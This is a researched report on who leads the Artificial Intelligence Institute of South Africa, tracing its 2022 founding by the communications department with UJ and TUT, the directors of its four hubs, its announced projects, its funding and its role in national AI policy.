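# Who leads the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa

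## How the institute was founded and how it is organised

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), the ministry for telecommunications, broadcasting and digital policy, founded the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA, also written AI-ISA or "the AI Institute") with two public universities, the University of Johannesburg (UJ) and Tshwane University of Technology (TUT) in Pretoria. The partners launched it on 30 November 2022 to carry out AI research, training and practical projects for government and industry. Each university hosts one of the institute's two hubs.

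It is unclear whether the institute exists in law apart from its founders, whom it answers to, and who could appoint or dismiss its head. The founding agreement probably covers all of this, but it does not turn up in public searches. The remaining evidence is the history of the founding and the department's own account of the bodies under it.

### The commission's recommendation

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR) proposed the AI institute. The "fourth industrial revolution", or 4IR, is a label for the present wave of connected digital, physical and biological technologies, including AI. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the commission in 2018 and named its members in 2019. Their task, according to The Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*, was to identify policies and plans that would make the country a competitive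 global player. The commission could only advise, so others would have to create whatever it proposed.

Two of the three founders that launched the institute in 2022, the communications department and UJ, had been closely involved from the start in the commission that recommended it. Ramaphosa chaired the commission, but Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, then the communications minister, wrote in the final report that he had delegated the role to her office, which also had to assemble the secretariat. The deputy chair was Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher who was then vice-chancellor (chief executive) of UJ. The commission had 33 members by its own count, though the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives Presidential Commission Report on 4IR* (2020) gives the number as 30.

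The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) describes three different versions of the institute.

- In the opening summary, the commissioners called AI a "bedrock technology" and wanted research and implementation capabilities in it "embedded within the state". The institute would also train people across society.
- In the chapter on infrastructure, they wrote that South Africa "should legislate" an AI institute as a public-private partnership. It would build capacity in neural networks, language processing and computer vision, and deal with ethical issues, but leave basic research to the universities. They had not decided where to put it. The text suggests the Centre for Advanced Computing, with a question mark.
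- In the chapter of recommendations, the proposal had grown into a "creative" institute for AI, big data, blockchain and cybersecurity together, which might also run a continental blockchain scheme to pay musicians their royalties within 24 hours.

The institute as founded matches none of the three closely. It works on AI but not blockchain or cybersecurity, and its hubs are inside universities. No act of Parliament creating it has been found. The commission is therefore good evidence of where the idea came from, but poor evidence of what powers the institute has or who runs it.

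Accounts of the institute also disagree about when the commission reported. AI Expo Africa's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa* gives 2019, while Power Law Africa's *South Africa* (2022) gives 2020. The correct year is 2020, and the earlier date probably refers to a draft. The commissioners began work in May 2019 and, by Ndabeni-Abrahams's account, tabled this initial diagnostic report on 7 November that year. In The Presidency's *President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR*, officials said they expected the final version by February 2020.

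The final diagnostic report is dated March 2020. Ndabeni-Abrahams and Marwala presented the commission's report to Ramaphosa on 6 August 2020, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). Cabinet approved it in September. On 6 October the minister announced its public release, with an AI institute as the second of eight priorities, according to SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020). The word "gazetted" in that headline was slightly early, because the Government Gazette issue containing the full text is dated 23 October.

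### Two launches

Ndabeni-Abrahams had left the ministry by the time the institute opened. Her successor, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, promised in her 2022/23 budget speech to launch it within the financial year. In September 2022 she said the government was setting it up with institutions of higher learning, as reported in TechCentral's *SA government to establish artificial intelligence institute* (2022).

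The institute was launched on 30 November 2022, 25 months after the gazette, at the Johannesburg Business School, which is part of UJ. Marwala spoke there as UJ's vice-chancellor and the commission's former deputy chair. The University of Johannesburg's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute* (2022) reports that he described the launch as coming "in record time".

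The November 2022 event seems to have founded the institute and opened the UJ hub, with the TUT hub announced but not yet formally open, though the sources conflict. The South African Government's advance notice, *Minister Khumbudzo Ntshavheni launches Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa* (2022), said the institute and both university hubs would be launched that afternoon, and ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported the day after the event that all three had been. But the TUT hub had its own launch on 24 March 2023, at TUT in Pretoria. In the South African Government's notice for that launch, *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches TUT hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023), TUT recalled taking part in "the launch of the UJ Hub in November 2022". The University of Johannesburg's *UJ and TUT collaborate to launch TUT Hub of the AI Institute* (2023) also describes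 the Pretoria hub as the second, after the one in Johannesburg.

The second launch has caused some confusion. By March 2023 the ministry had changed hands again, and Mondli Gungubele was the minister on stage. IOL's *Tshwane University of Technology leads the way through artificial intelligence* credits him with having launched the institute at UJ as well, but Ntshavheni did that. UJ's own report of the day is also inconsistent. It quotes Letlhokwa Mpedi, who had succeeded Marwala as vice-chancellor, as dating the institute to "the end of November" and then saying, "Today, marks the launch of the AI." Any account that dates the institute from March 2023, or names Gungubele as its founding minister, has mistaken the opening of the second hub for the founding of the institute.

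### One department, two universities, two hubs

At the first launch, UJ said the institute would be "broken down into two hubs". The Johannesburg Business School hosts one, and TUT hosts the other on its Pretoria campus. Each hub runs what the founders call catalytic projects in its own group of economic sectors. Gungubele listed automotive, health, transport, digital identity and mobility for TUT, and manufacturing, mining and criminal justice among the sectors for Johannesburg.

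The government's two notices and UJ's two reports mention no head office, central staff, board or other body above the hubs. On this evidence, the institute consists of two hubs backed by the department, and it may not have a central leadership post.

The founders' remarks at the TUT launch left it unclear who controls the institute. The university's vice-chancellor, Tinyiko Maluleke, spoke of being "guided by" the department, according to ITWeb. Gungubele described the two universities as "currently at the helm" of the institute. These descriptions could both be accurate if the department sets the direction and the universities run the institute. But both men were speaking at a celebration, and neither said who would decide if the universities disagreed with each other or with the minister.

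The founders meant the institute to grow. In Connecting Africa's *SA minister says AI institute should execute ideas*, the minister said that it would launch four more hubs with four other universities in 2023, as part of a network that would eventually link to centres of excellence across southern Africa. Six hubs would have been hard to manage without a central office. No such office appears in the public record, perhaps partly because two universities in neighbouring cities can manage with much less, though this is a guess.

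### Its standing in government

Web searches for the institute's legal form turn up no founding agreement and no list of board members. Some agreement presumably exists, since three public institutions could hardly share projects without one. There is also no sign of a founding statute. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (2025) lists the acts of Parliament that underpin its work in its annual report for the year to 31 March 2025, and none of them sets up an AI institute.

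A search of the national company register, kept by the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, would show whether the partners ever incorporated the institute, for instance as a non-profit company. If the institute has its own website, it would normally list a board or management committee there. If neither source helps, anyone can request the founding agreement under the Promotion of Access to Information Act, South Africa's freedom-of-information law. The request could go to any of the three founders, since all are public bodies.

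The best evidence to hand comes from the same annual report, in which the department sets out the entities that report to its minister. There are eleven:

- the National Electronic Media Institute of South Africa (NEMISA), which teaches digital and broadcasting skills
- the Universal Service and Access Agency, and the fund that goes with it
- the body that administers the .za internet domain
- the Post Office
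- the State Information Technology Agency
- Broadband Infraco, a state network company
- Sentech, which distributes broadcast signals
- the South African Broadcasting Corporation
- the communications regulator, ICASA
- the Film and Publication Board

The department gives a legal mandate, a financial relationship and a description of its work for each entity it lists, but it does not list the AI institute.

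This is fairly strong evidence that the department does not treat the institute as one of its public entities. The evidence is stronger because NEMISA is on the list even though the department set it up as a non-profit under company law, which shows that a body does not need its own act of Parliament to be included. If the department had created the AI institute as a company under its own control, the institute would probably be listed too. The omission does not look like a slip in one year's report. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Eleven entities, one minister and a very long road to recovery* (2026) also counts eleven bodies under the department, and although it includes Postbank and leaves out the universal service fund, it does not list the institute either.

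The institute's absence from the list does not mean that it has closed. On 7 August 2025 the acting director of the TUT hub attended a forum on AI policy in Pretoria, convened by Gungubele, by then deputy minister, as Mkize (2025) reported for TUT. The head of the department signed the annual report three weeks later, so the list omitted the institute while one of its hubs was visibly working with the department. The omission also does not show whether the department funds the institute. The department records its financial relationship only with the bodies on the list, and it could pay a university for a project without making that project a public entity. A company that the universities had registered themselves would not necessarily appear on the list either.

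The institute is most likely a partnership by agreement, with each hub a unit of the university that hosts it. SAnews' *Cabinet welcomes launch of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of SA* (2022) describes it as "a collaboration" between the department and the two universities, which is consistent with this arrangement. If so, each university appoints and pays the people who run its hub, and the minister can influence them through funding and persuasion but cannot hire or fire them. This is an inference that a company record or a copy of the agreement could disprove.

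The arrangement would also leave the institute outside the department's usual supervision. One of the department's six programmes oversees public entities, but it would not normally cover a university unit. The department would have to rely on what its partners chose to report. In the same annual report, it admitted difficulty in monitoring the plan that grew out of the presidential commission because stakeholders submitted their progress reports late. That passage does not name the institute, so it is unclear whether the hubs were among the late stakeholders.

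Three other organisations are easy to mistake for the institute. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research is a network across nine universities that receives its public funding through the science ministry, according to iAfrica. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) lists it separately from the institute. The South African Artificial Intelligence Association is an industry body, and the Wits MIND Institute belongs to the University of the Witwatersrand, also in Johannesburg; neither is one of the institute's two hubs.

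## Who directs the institute and its two hubs

No director of the whole institute appears in the public record. Anish Kurien was already acting director of the TUT hub in 2023 and still was in March 2026. Carol Tetsoane was a coordinator of the UJ hub in August 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone directs that hub.

The Central University of Technology (CUT), in the Free State, opened a third hub in February 2024 (Mzekandaba, 2024, *South Africa scales up number of AI hubs*). The fourth, a defence research unit at the Military Academy in Saldanha, was due to open on 3 May that year (South African Government, *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches fourth hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute*). By February 2025, TUT was calling its own hub one of four (Mkize, 2025, *TUT’s AI Hub Acting Director, Prof Anish Kurien, part of SA’s delegation*). The institute still has no known director, which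 is odder now that it has four hubs than it was at the launch.

### The institute as a whole

Web searches for a director, chief executive, board or steering committee of the institute found no names. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Annual Report for the 2024 / 2025 Financial Year* (2025) includes an organisation chart that runs from the minister through the director-general to six programmes and does not show the institute. In the report's foreword, the minister counted the institute's "successful operationalisation" among the year's achievements but did not mention who runs it.

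An empty search proves little, since plenty of small public bodies have poor websites. But there were several occasions on which a director would probably have appeared:

- At the launch in November 2022, the guests included the minister, both vice-chancellors and the department's acting director-general. AI Expo Africa lists people who represented each hub, but nobody who represented the institute.
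- Five days later the *Daily Maverick*, a South African news outlet, ran an article introducing the institute, which UJ republished as Mpedi, Maluleke and colleagues (2022), in *South Africa’s new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy*. Its four authors were the minister, the two vice-chancellors and UJ's incoming vice-chancellor.
- The August 2025 forum in Pretoria was about forming a national network of AI experts. In a photo caption, Mkize (2025), in *TUT in crucial talks to establish National AI Network of Experts*, identified representatives of three hubs and two department officials, but no one from the institute itself.

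The forum is the most informative of these because the institute had been running for almost three years by then and the meeting was about the institute's own subject.

In April 2024, more than 16 months after the launch, Kurien told Mzekandaba that "the idea" was to have a national footprint "by having an institute operating at national level". This sounds like a description of something still to come, though the wording is loose and Kurien may only have meant the network of hubs.

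Searches turn up one steering committee, which Stellenbosch University's *Launch of the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit (DAIRU)* (2024) places at the Faculty of Military Science in Saldanha. The committee belongs to the defence hub and has no known authority over the other three.

The institute therefore most likely has no post of director. The founders may instead meet as a committee whose members they have never listed publicly.

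### The TUT hub

Vathiswa Papu-Zamxaka, TUT's deputy vice-chancellor for research, innovation and engagement, represented the hub at the 2022 launch. There is no sign that Papu-Zamxaka directed it. The hub had not formally opened by then, and TUT may have sent Papu-Zamxaka as the executive responsible for research.

Kurien's title first appears in a 2023 press release from Press Portal, *The South African Artificial Intelligence Industry Association Launches in Pretoria*. No announcement of the appointment has been found, so Kurien may have led the hub from its opening in March 2023 or taken over later that year.

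Kurien has remained acting director since. Mzekandaba used the title in April 2024, and Mkize (2024) used it that October in *New study by TUT and Intel looks into Africa’s readiness*. The Tshwane University of Technology's *TUT contributes to high-level discussions on AI for World Development Report* (2026), dated 18 March 2026, is the most recent source to confirm it. By then, Kurien had been acting director for more than two years, and perhaps for almost three.

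That is a long time for an acting appointment, and TUT does not seem to have explained it. Perhaps the hub has no budget for a permanent post, or Kurien's other job makes a permanent appointment awkward, but both are guesses. Nothing later than March confirms that the post is still an acting one in December 2026, so "acting director as of March 2026" is the safer description.

Kurien also directs the French South African Institute of Technology (F'SATI) and is a professor in TUT's Department of Electrical Engineering. F'SATI houses a research chair in applied machine learning and AI that TUT won in 2025, according to *TUT clinches prestigious AI Research Chair, elevating its global standing in innovation* (Tshisikhawe, 2025). Karim Djouani leads the chair and Kurien supports it. TUT's partner in the chair is the National Research Foundation, a state research funder, and TUT's council contributed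 substantial money.

Kurien also worked with Bienvenu Agbokponto Soglo, who handles government affairs in Africa for the chipmaker Intel, to study how ready African universities are to teach AI skills. They found that many sub-Saharan countries were poorly prepared to benefit from AI, and Mkize reported that South Africa was among the least ready of the countries they examined. Intel has some interest in the subject because it sells hardware that better-prepared countries would buy.

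Much of Kurien's visible work as acting director is representing the hub elsewhere. In February 2025 Kurien attended the AI Action Summit in Paris as part of a 17-member South African delegation that included three experts from the country's public universities, Kurien among them. In March 2026 TUT sent Kurien to a World Bank consultation in Pretoria for a report on AI and development.

Kurien appears to direct the TUT hub, not the whole institute. TUT's own writers consistently call Kurien the director of the hub, and they would have had every reason to use the grander title if Kurien held it. Kurien does come closest to being the institute's public face, and told the press in 2024 that a fourth hub was coming, which sounds like something an institute's director would announce.

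### The UJ hub

The evidence for who directs the UJ hub is much weaker. Two professors, Babu Paul and Ajit Jaokar, represented it at the launch. AI Expo Africa describes Paul as a director of UJ's Institute for Intelligent Systems, a different body, and gives no administrative post for Jaokar. These descriptions don't show that either professor ran the hub then or runs it now.

Randall Carolissen, dean of the Johannesburg Business School, spoke about the hub at the opening of its Pretoria counterpart in March 2023. According to the University of Johannesburg, Carolissen said that public and private organisations had inundated the hub with requests to work together. The school hosts the hub, so the dean may have been the senior person responsible for it. But Carolissen spoke as dean, and no source gives Carolissen a title at the hub.

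Tetsoane is the only person identified in the sources found as holding a post at the hub after the launch. Mkize's photo caption from the August 2025 forum lists Tetsoane as "UJ AI Hub Coordinator". The same caption has "Director" for the head of the CUT hub and "Acting Director" for Kurien, so "Coordinator" was probably deliberate.

This evidence is still weak, because someone at another university wrote the caption and no UJ page confirming it has turned up. The title is also ambiguous, since some coordinators run a unit while others organise its work for a director or dean. It would be reasonable to describe Tetsoane as the hub's coordinator in August 2025, but not as its director.

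A week after the forum, UJ sent three other academics to a business summit on AI, according to the university's *UJ thought leaders shape the Future of AI*. They were the vice-chancellor, an associate professor of education leadership and Arthur Mutambara, who directs UJ's Institute for the Future of Knowledge. UJ introduced all three by their university posts, none of which was at the hub.

### The two newer hubs

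Elisha Markus was director of the Central University of Technology (CUT) hub in August 2025, according to Mkize. The university's *Prof. Elisha Markus' Inaugural Professorial Address* announced the professor's inaugural lecture, on smart networks and human-centred decisions. The university set up the hub with the department and the Free State provincial government, according to its *CUT’s AI Hub offers new research and innovation opportunities*.

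No name has turned up for the head of the defence hub. According to Stellenbosch University, a research centre called CEMIS hosts it. The communications department and the Department of Defence launched it together. This makes a single chain of command for the institute even less likely, because neither the communications minister nor a professor at TUT or UJ has authority over a military academy.

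### What the universities and the department can decide

The hubs are probably university units. If so, each university's vice-chancellor, under its council, would normally decide who heads the hub, what staff and space it gets, and whether it continues. A vice-chancellor has no say over a hub at another university.

By the launch, UJ had already chosen Letlhokwa Mpedi to succeed Tshilidzi Marwala as vice-chancellor. Mpedi was in office by March 2023 and still there on 14 August 2025. At TUT, Tinyiko Maluleke has been vice-chancellor throughout the hub's known history. The latest dated confirmation is from 4 March 2025, when Maluleke opened a seminar that the hub hosted (Maluleke, 2025, *VC Welcome Remarks at the AI Seminar*). South African vice-chancellors usually serve fixed terms, so whether Maluleke is still in office needs to be checked.

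The communications ministry has changed leaders more often. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister at the 2022 launch, was Minister in the Presidency in April 2026, according to The Presidency's *Annual Performance Plan 2026/2027* (2026). Mondli Gungubele succeeded her at communications and was still minister when the government announced the defence hub in May 2024. Solly Malatsi took over after that year's general election and was still in office in June 2026, according to the South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi welcomes Telkom's annual financial results*.

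Gungubele stayed on as deputy minister under Malatsi, whom he addressed as minister in Parliament in July 2025 (Gungubele, 2025, *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2025/26*). He also kept much of the AI work, leading the delegation to Paris and convening the Pretoria forum, so he was the politician most visibly involved with the hubs in 2025.

A minister can set policy, decide whether the department continues to support the institute and ask the universities to take on particular work. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, is responsible for spending as the department's accounting officer, so any payment to a hub would need her approval or that of an official acting for her. She was acting director-general at the launch, but by July 2025 her title no longer included "acting". She appeared before a parliamentary committee as permanent director-general on 26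 May 2026, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

In its performance record for 2022/23, the department says only that it "coordinated" the institute's establishment. It lists this work under a programme for digital skills and online government services, which spent R62.5 million in total in 2024/25. If any of that went to the hubs, the programme still had many other things to pay for.

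Below Jordan-Dyani, the official closest to the institute is probably M. Mashologu, the deputy director-general for digital society and economy. Mashologu attended the 2025 forum and was the contact for comments on the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). This is a guess based on the job title and those two facts, as no source found puts Mashologu in charge of the institute. Jeanette Morwane, who dealt with emerging technologies in May 2026, was an acting chief director. Acting titles have been common in the department, which ran until March 2025 on a temporary structure meant to last no more than 12 months.

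### The posts, and how to check them

| Post | Holder | In post since | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the whole institute | No one found | – | – |
| TUT hub, acting director | Anish Kurien | 2023 or earlier | 18 March 2026 (Tshwane University of Technology) |
| UJ hub, coordinator | Carol Tetsoane | Unknown | August 2025 (Mkize) |
| CUT hub, director | Elisha Markus | Unknown | August 2025 (Mkize) |
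| Defence hub, head | No one found | – | – |
| UJ vice-chancellor | Letlhokwa Mpedi | By March 2023 | 14 August 2025 (University of Johannesburg) |
| TUT vice-chancellor | Tinyiko Maluleke | By November 2022 | 4 March 2025 (Maluleke) |
| Minister | Solly Malatsi | Mid-2024 | June 2026 (South African Government) |
| Director-general | Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani | Acting by November 2022, permanent by July 2025 | 26 May 2026 (Moonstone) |

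Any of these people may have left since the last date given. To check a title:

1. Read it to the end. "Director" often belongs to some other institute. Kurien directs F'SATI, Paul directed the Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Benjamin Rosman, who heads the minister's AI policy panel, directs the MIND Institute at Wits University. None of them is known to direct the AI institute.
2. Look for the newest dated page from the employer: the university for a hub head or vice-chancellor, and the government for a minister or director-general. A press release shows who held a post on the day it came out. TUT's news stories also exist in more than one copy online, so two matching pages may be a single source.
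3. Check loose titles against an official source. Mkize calls Gungubele "Minister" at one point in the August 2025 report, a year after he had become deputy minister. The department has his title right in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum*.
4. If the newest page is more than a few months old, write to the hub and the university's human resources office. Ask for the exact title, the starting date, whether the appointment is acting and whom the holder reports to. For the UJ hub, also ask whether there is a director above the coordinator.

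## What the institute set out to do and what it has delivered

The founders announced twelve projects at the launch, but there is no public evidence that either of the two original hubs has finished any. The TUT hub has still published a study with Intel, hosted an international seminar and announced a training centre. There is much less public evidence of work by the UJ hub. It is not known how much, if anything, the department has paid towards either hub.

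### What the founders wanted

The founders all expected the institute to help the economy, but they differed on how. Tshilidzi Marwala wanted "a common base" for applying AI to health, agriculture, finance, mining, manufacturing and government, according to the University of Johannesburg. ITWeb reported that he also expected the institute to share knowledge of AI with industry and the public, while the universities continued basic research. Tinyiko Maluleke called it "the nerve centre" from which the country would shape its digital future.

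Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister, wanted results outside the universities. According to Connecting Africa, she said that research had a reputation for never reaching the market, and that the institute should therefore try ideas out as well as study them. She cared more about the effect of research on society than about how much of it a university produced in a year. Her aim is the most useful one for judging the institute because it suggests checking whether anyone outside the universities has used something the institute made.

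Cabinet expected the institute to expand the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools, according to SAnews. Michalsons, a South African law firm, listed this as one of the institute's two main purposes, along with bridging the digital divide. But none of the twelve projects was about schools. In their joint article, Mpedi and colleagues instead promised schools virtual laboratories for teaching science without a real one, as the institute's "first product".

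There is also a more formal list. Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo (2024), in *A Study on the AI Landscape of Universities in Africa*, refer to a "strategic implementation framework" for the institute with five objectives:

- collaboration with the rest of Africa
- development of industry and small businesses
- research and development
- governance, regulation and ethics
- training

They quote no targets or dates from it. The founders gave only one firm target in public, Ntshavheni's promise of four more hubs in 2023. Two hubs opened, both in 2024.

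### The twelve catalytic projects

AI Expo Africa lists nine projects for the UJ hub and three for the TUT hub. But by March 2023, TUT was involved in four of the nine projects on UJ's list, according to the South African Government. That month, the University of Johannesburg said its hub was working on three projects from the list and on a "virtual market place" that was not on it.

In the table, "under way" means that TUT or UJ has described work in the field since the start of 2024. "Untraceable" means that searches found no such description and no product, user, publication or budget. None of the projects counts as delivered.

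| Project | Hub at launch | Evidence after the launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for mining | UJ | None found | Untraceable |
| Government cloud | UJ | None found | Untraceable |
| AI training for public servants | UJ | TUT said in March 2023 that it was involved | Untraceable |
| Motor industry infrastructure | UJ | TUT said in March 2023 that it was involved | Untraceable |
| Biometric system | UJ | UJ reported work in March 2023 | Untraceable since then |
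| Criminal justice system | UJ | UJ reported work in March 2023 | Untraceable since then |
| Modernising public services | UJ | TUT said in March 2023 that it was involved | Untraceable |
| Coal renewal | UJ | None found | Untraceable |
| Farming and food production | UJ | Both universities reported work in March 2023 | Untraceable at UJ, under way at TUT |
| Manufacturing | TUT | Kurien described activities in April 2024 | Under way |
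| Healthcare | TUT | Maluleke described work in March 2025 | Under way |
| Agriculture 5.0 | TUT | TUT researchers presented farming projects in March 2025 | Under way |

"Under way" is a generous label, since TUT has mostly described fields of research rather than specific projects with a start date and a client. "Untraceable" may be too harsh in some cases, because the government might have good reasons to keep a biometric or criminal justice system out of the news, and university websites are often out of date. But a government cloud or a training course for public servants would have many users, and after four years some of them would probably have mentioned it in public.

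Mondli Gungubele said in March 2023 that the catalytic projects were "already in place" at both universities. This could well have been true if the projects were research the universities had been doing anyway.

### What the TUT hub has done

Anish Kurien, acting director of the TUT hub, told Mzekandaba in April 2024 that the university had worked on AI for quite some time and had brought together many of its research projects to support the hub. A TUT project in farming or healthcare may therefore be older than the hub.

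The study with Intel clearly belongs to the hub, since Kurien wrote it as acting director. It is dated March 2024, and its authors say Intel initiated it. They chose 11 countries across Africa and searched university websites and other free online sources for AI degrees, research institutes, national policies and corporate partners. They do not mention any survey or interviews.

For South Africa, they list six master's programmes in AI or robotics, at four universities and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. None of the six is at TUT. They judged that North African universities had the most mature AI teaching, followed by those in South Africa and Mauritius, then East Africa and finally West Africa. But they warned that this ranking might be inaccurate, because many universities publish so little about their courses.

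TUT's press release makes the study sound more critical of South Africa than it is. Mkize's claim that South Africa was among the least ready countries is not in the study. The study places South Africa in the second-ranked region for AI teaching and in one of the two top-ranked regions for research institutes. The claim may come from the study's comparison of national policies, where South Africa did lag. It was still working on a framework, while Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Senegal already had national strategies.

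Intel's involvement also shows in a passage on the cost of equipment, which describes Intel's "AI PC", introduced three months earlier, as a way to make AI training more affordable. This is a reason for caution about the study's call for more investment in AI equipment, though not about its list of degrees. The study is a useful directory of courses and institutes as of early 2024, but weak evidence of how ready any country is.

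TUT and Intel signed a memorandum of understanding in 2023. Tshisikhawe (2024) announced that the hub and Intel would open an AI Career Tech Centre on 22 May 2024, with Intel hardware and more than 200 hours of training material. Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo place the centre on TUT's Pretoria West campus and link it to an honours-level programme in electrical engineering. No later source has been found that confirms the opening or reports how many people the centre has trained. That number would be especially useful because Kurien told Mzekandaba that the hub had put a lot of its effort into AI skills.

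The hub held its seminar on 4 and 5 March 2025. The French Embassy supported the event, which brought together researchers from South Africa, France, Switzerland and Greece, according to Mkize (2025), in *TUT convenes top AI researchers from SA and Europe*. The first day covered telecommunications and farming, with TUT researchers presenting projects in both, and the second covered healthcare, transport and education. Kurien called the seminar the start of a continuing conversation, but no resulting joint project or publication has been found.

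In his welcome speech, Maluleke praised the hub's "amazing strides" over its first two years. He said it had worked on food security under climate change and on healthcare for people with disabilities or severe injuries, but he did not name a product, a clinic or a farm. At the hub's launch two years earlier, he had imagined a prospective student called Lerato, who by 2025 could apply for a residence and funding in one place thanks to AI. He did not mention Lerato in the welcome speech, and TUT's other reports on the hub do not describe such a system.

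The research chair that Karim Djouani leads at F'SATI belongs to the university, not the hub. Tshisikhawe quotes Vathiswa Papu-Zamxaka, the deputy vice-chancellor for research, as saying that the chair followed the hub's launch and strengthened TUT's position in AI. The same researchers may well work for both the chair and the hub, but the chair's known funding came from outside the institute, so the chair is not evidence of what the institute has funded or produced.

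### What the UJ hub has done

The UJ hub started with nine of the twelve projects, but only one later activity can clearly be attributed to it. On 11 and 12 September 2023, the hub and UJ's Centre for Data and Digital Communications hosted a workshop on technology policy and regulation, according to the University of Johannesburg's *JBS hosts Google Africa Internet Academy* (2023). The workshop was the fifth edition of an existing Google event.

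After that, public mentions of the hub are scarce. In *Johannesburg Business School*, the University of Johannesburg's news listing for the school that hosts the hub, the last headline to name the institute dates from March 2023. A later version of the listing runs to September 2025, and its recent headlines do not name the institute either. Headlines are weak evidence, though, and the listing omits some events, such as the September 2023 workshop. The hub still had a coordinator in August 2025, so it had not closed.

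UJ as a whole has been busy with AI and related technology over the same period:

- At the launch, its vice-chancellor said that UJ would make AI literacy a compulsory course for all students, as htxt (2022) reported. This was a decision about the university's curriculum.
- The business school's virtual reality courtroom won an African innovation award in 2024. UJ presented it as a tool for legal education, so it is probably not the "criminal justice system development" on the launch list.
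- UJ has opened a centre that will develop AI and virtual reality tools for teaching science and related subjects, according to Bizcommunity's *UJ opens new education centre with focus on AI, VR*. This is the closest match to the virtual laboratories that the founders promised, but nothing found connects the centre to the institute or shows that any school has received a virtual laboratory from the hub.
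- In July 2026, UJ's Centre for Applied Data Science launched an AI training programme with the mobile operator Vodacom and Amazon Web Services, running from short courses to PhDs, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *Vodacom's AI Lab, UJ Centre for Applied Data Science and AWS Team*.

The last of these is close to what the institute's founders meant by skills and industry partnerships, but UJ ran it through a different centre.

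### The money

In its 2024/25 annual report, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies records a transfer of R96.961 million to NEMISA, a digital skills institute that is one of its public entities. The department also reports NEMISA's results for the year, including 60,070 people trained in digital literacy and 3,637 in digital technologies. Readers can use these figures to judge whether the training was worth the money.

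Nobody can do this for the AI institute. The table of transfers to public entities does not include it. A second table, for all other organisations, lists seven recipients, all international bodies such as the Universal Postal Union, to which the department paid about R41 million in membership fees. Neither table lists a payment to UJ or TUT. The department also recorded no donor funds or conditional grants.

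This makes a regular grant to the hubs in 2024/25 unlikely, but it does not rule out other payments. The department could have bought services from a university, which would come under goods and services rather than transfers, or paid start-up money in an earlier year. The annexures to the financial statements are the next place to check, followed by the department's annual reports for 2022/23 and 2023/24. The universities' own accounts would also show any grant they received.

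Searches for later budgets and parliamentary replies turn up no figure for the institute, though there are figures for other public AI research. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, told Parliament that the state had invested R484 million over four years in AI, blockchain and related technologies. The recipients included the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, which is separate from the institute.

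In a table of South African research institutes, Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo list the communications department under "Funder/Stakeholder" for both original hubs, and add Intel and a company called Augmented Startups for TUT. A name in that column could mean a large grant or just an interest in the work. The French Embassy supported the seminar, though Mkize does not say with how much. Michalsons asked in 2022 how the government would fund the institute, and there is still no public answer.

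### Is the institute operational?

The department says the institute is operational. In the annual report that contains Solly Malatsi's claim of "successful operationalisation", the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, listed the institute's "launch and operationalisation" as a highlight of 2024/25, although the launch was two financial years earlier. She may have been thinking of the defence hub, which Gungubele opened in May 2024 (Mzekandaba, 2024, *SA opens Africa’s first military-focused AI hub*).

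The claim that the hubs are "operational" is fair if the word means that they are open and active. The TUT hub clearly qualifies. The defence hub co-hosted an international meeting on responsible military AI in November 2024, six months after it opened, and the deputy defence minister spoke there, according to Stellenbosch University. The CUT hub has a director and plans to focus on farming. The UJ hub is the only one that may not qualify.

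The word "successful" is harder to support. Neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani gave a number of people trained, products finished or rand spent. Jordan-Dyani's plans for the three years to 2027/28 include targets for AI policy and digital skills but none for the institute. No outside user of anything the institute made is publicly known, so there is no public evidence of success by Ntshavheni's test. Malatsi's foreword is also not a very reliable guide to quality, because the same sentence praises progress on the national AI policy, and ITWeb reported that the department withdrew the draft of that policy in 2026.

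The universities' best defence is that the institute uses staff, laboratories and students they already have. In their joint article, the founders wrote that UJ and TUT had "considerable capabilities" in the project areas and more than 100,000 students between them. A new central institute might have spent its first few years hiring staff and finding premises. The later hubs follow the same approach. The Central University of Technology said its own digital strategy would guide its hub, and an existing research centre hosts the defence hub.

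The evidence supports some of this. Four hubs opened in less than 18 months with no visible grant from the department, which a new organisation would have struggled to do. The TUT hub could also draw on researchers who already had farming and telecommunications projects to present at its seminar.

But the approach makes it very hard to tell what the institute has added. If a hub collects projects that a university was already running, most of the results would have come about without it. UJ is the more worrying example. Its most visible AI work since 2023 has gone through other centres, and little has since been heard of the hub's nine projects. UJ has plenty of AI expertise and willing partners, so a shortage of capacity does not explain this. More likely, the hub has little money or authority of its own, and UJ's researchers have no particular reason to work through it.

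Each hub could settle much of this by publishing the start date, budget and name of an outside user for each of its projects. A project that began after the hub opened, with money the hub raised, would be good evidence that the institute had made a difference.

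## The institute's part in national AI policy

South Africa has not adopted a national AI policy, so no policy gives the institute a formal role. The department's National AI Plan aimed to strengthen the institute, but its Policy Framework of August 2024 does not mention it. The Draft National AI Policy of April 2026 proposed to review the institute's mandate and give the institute sufficient funding, but the minister withdrew it after 16 days.

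### The institute as a step towards a policy

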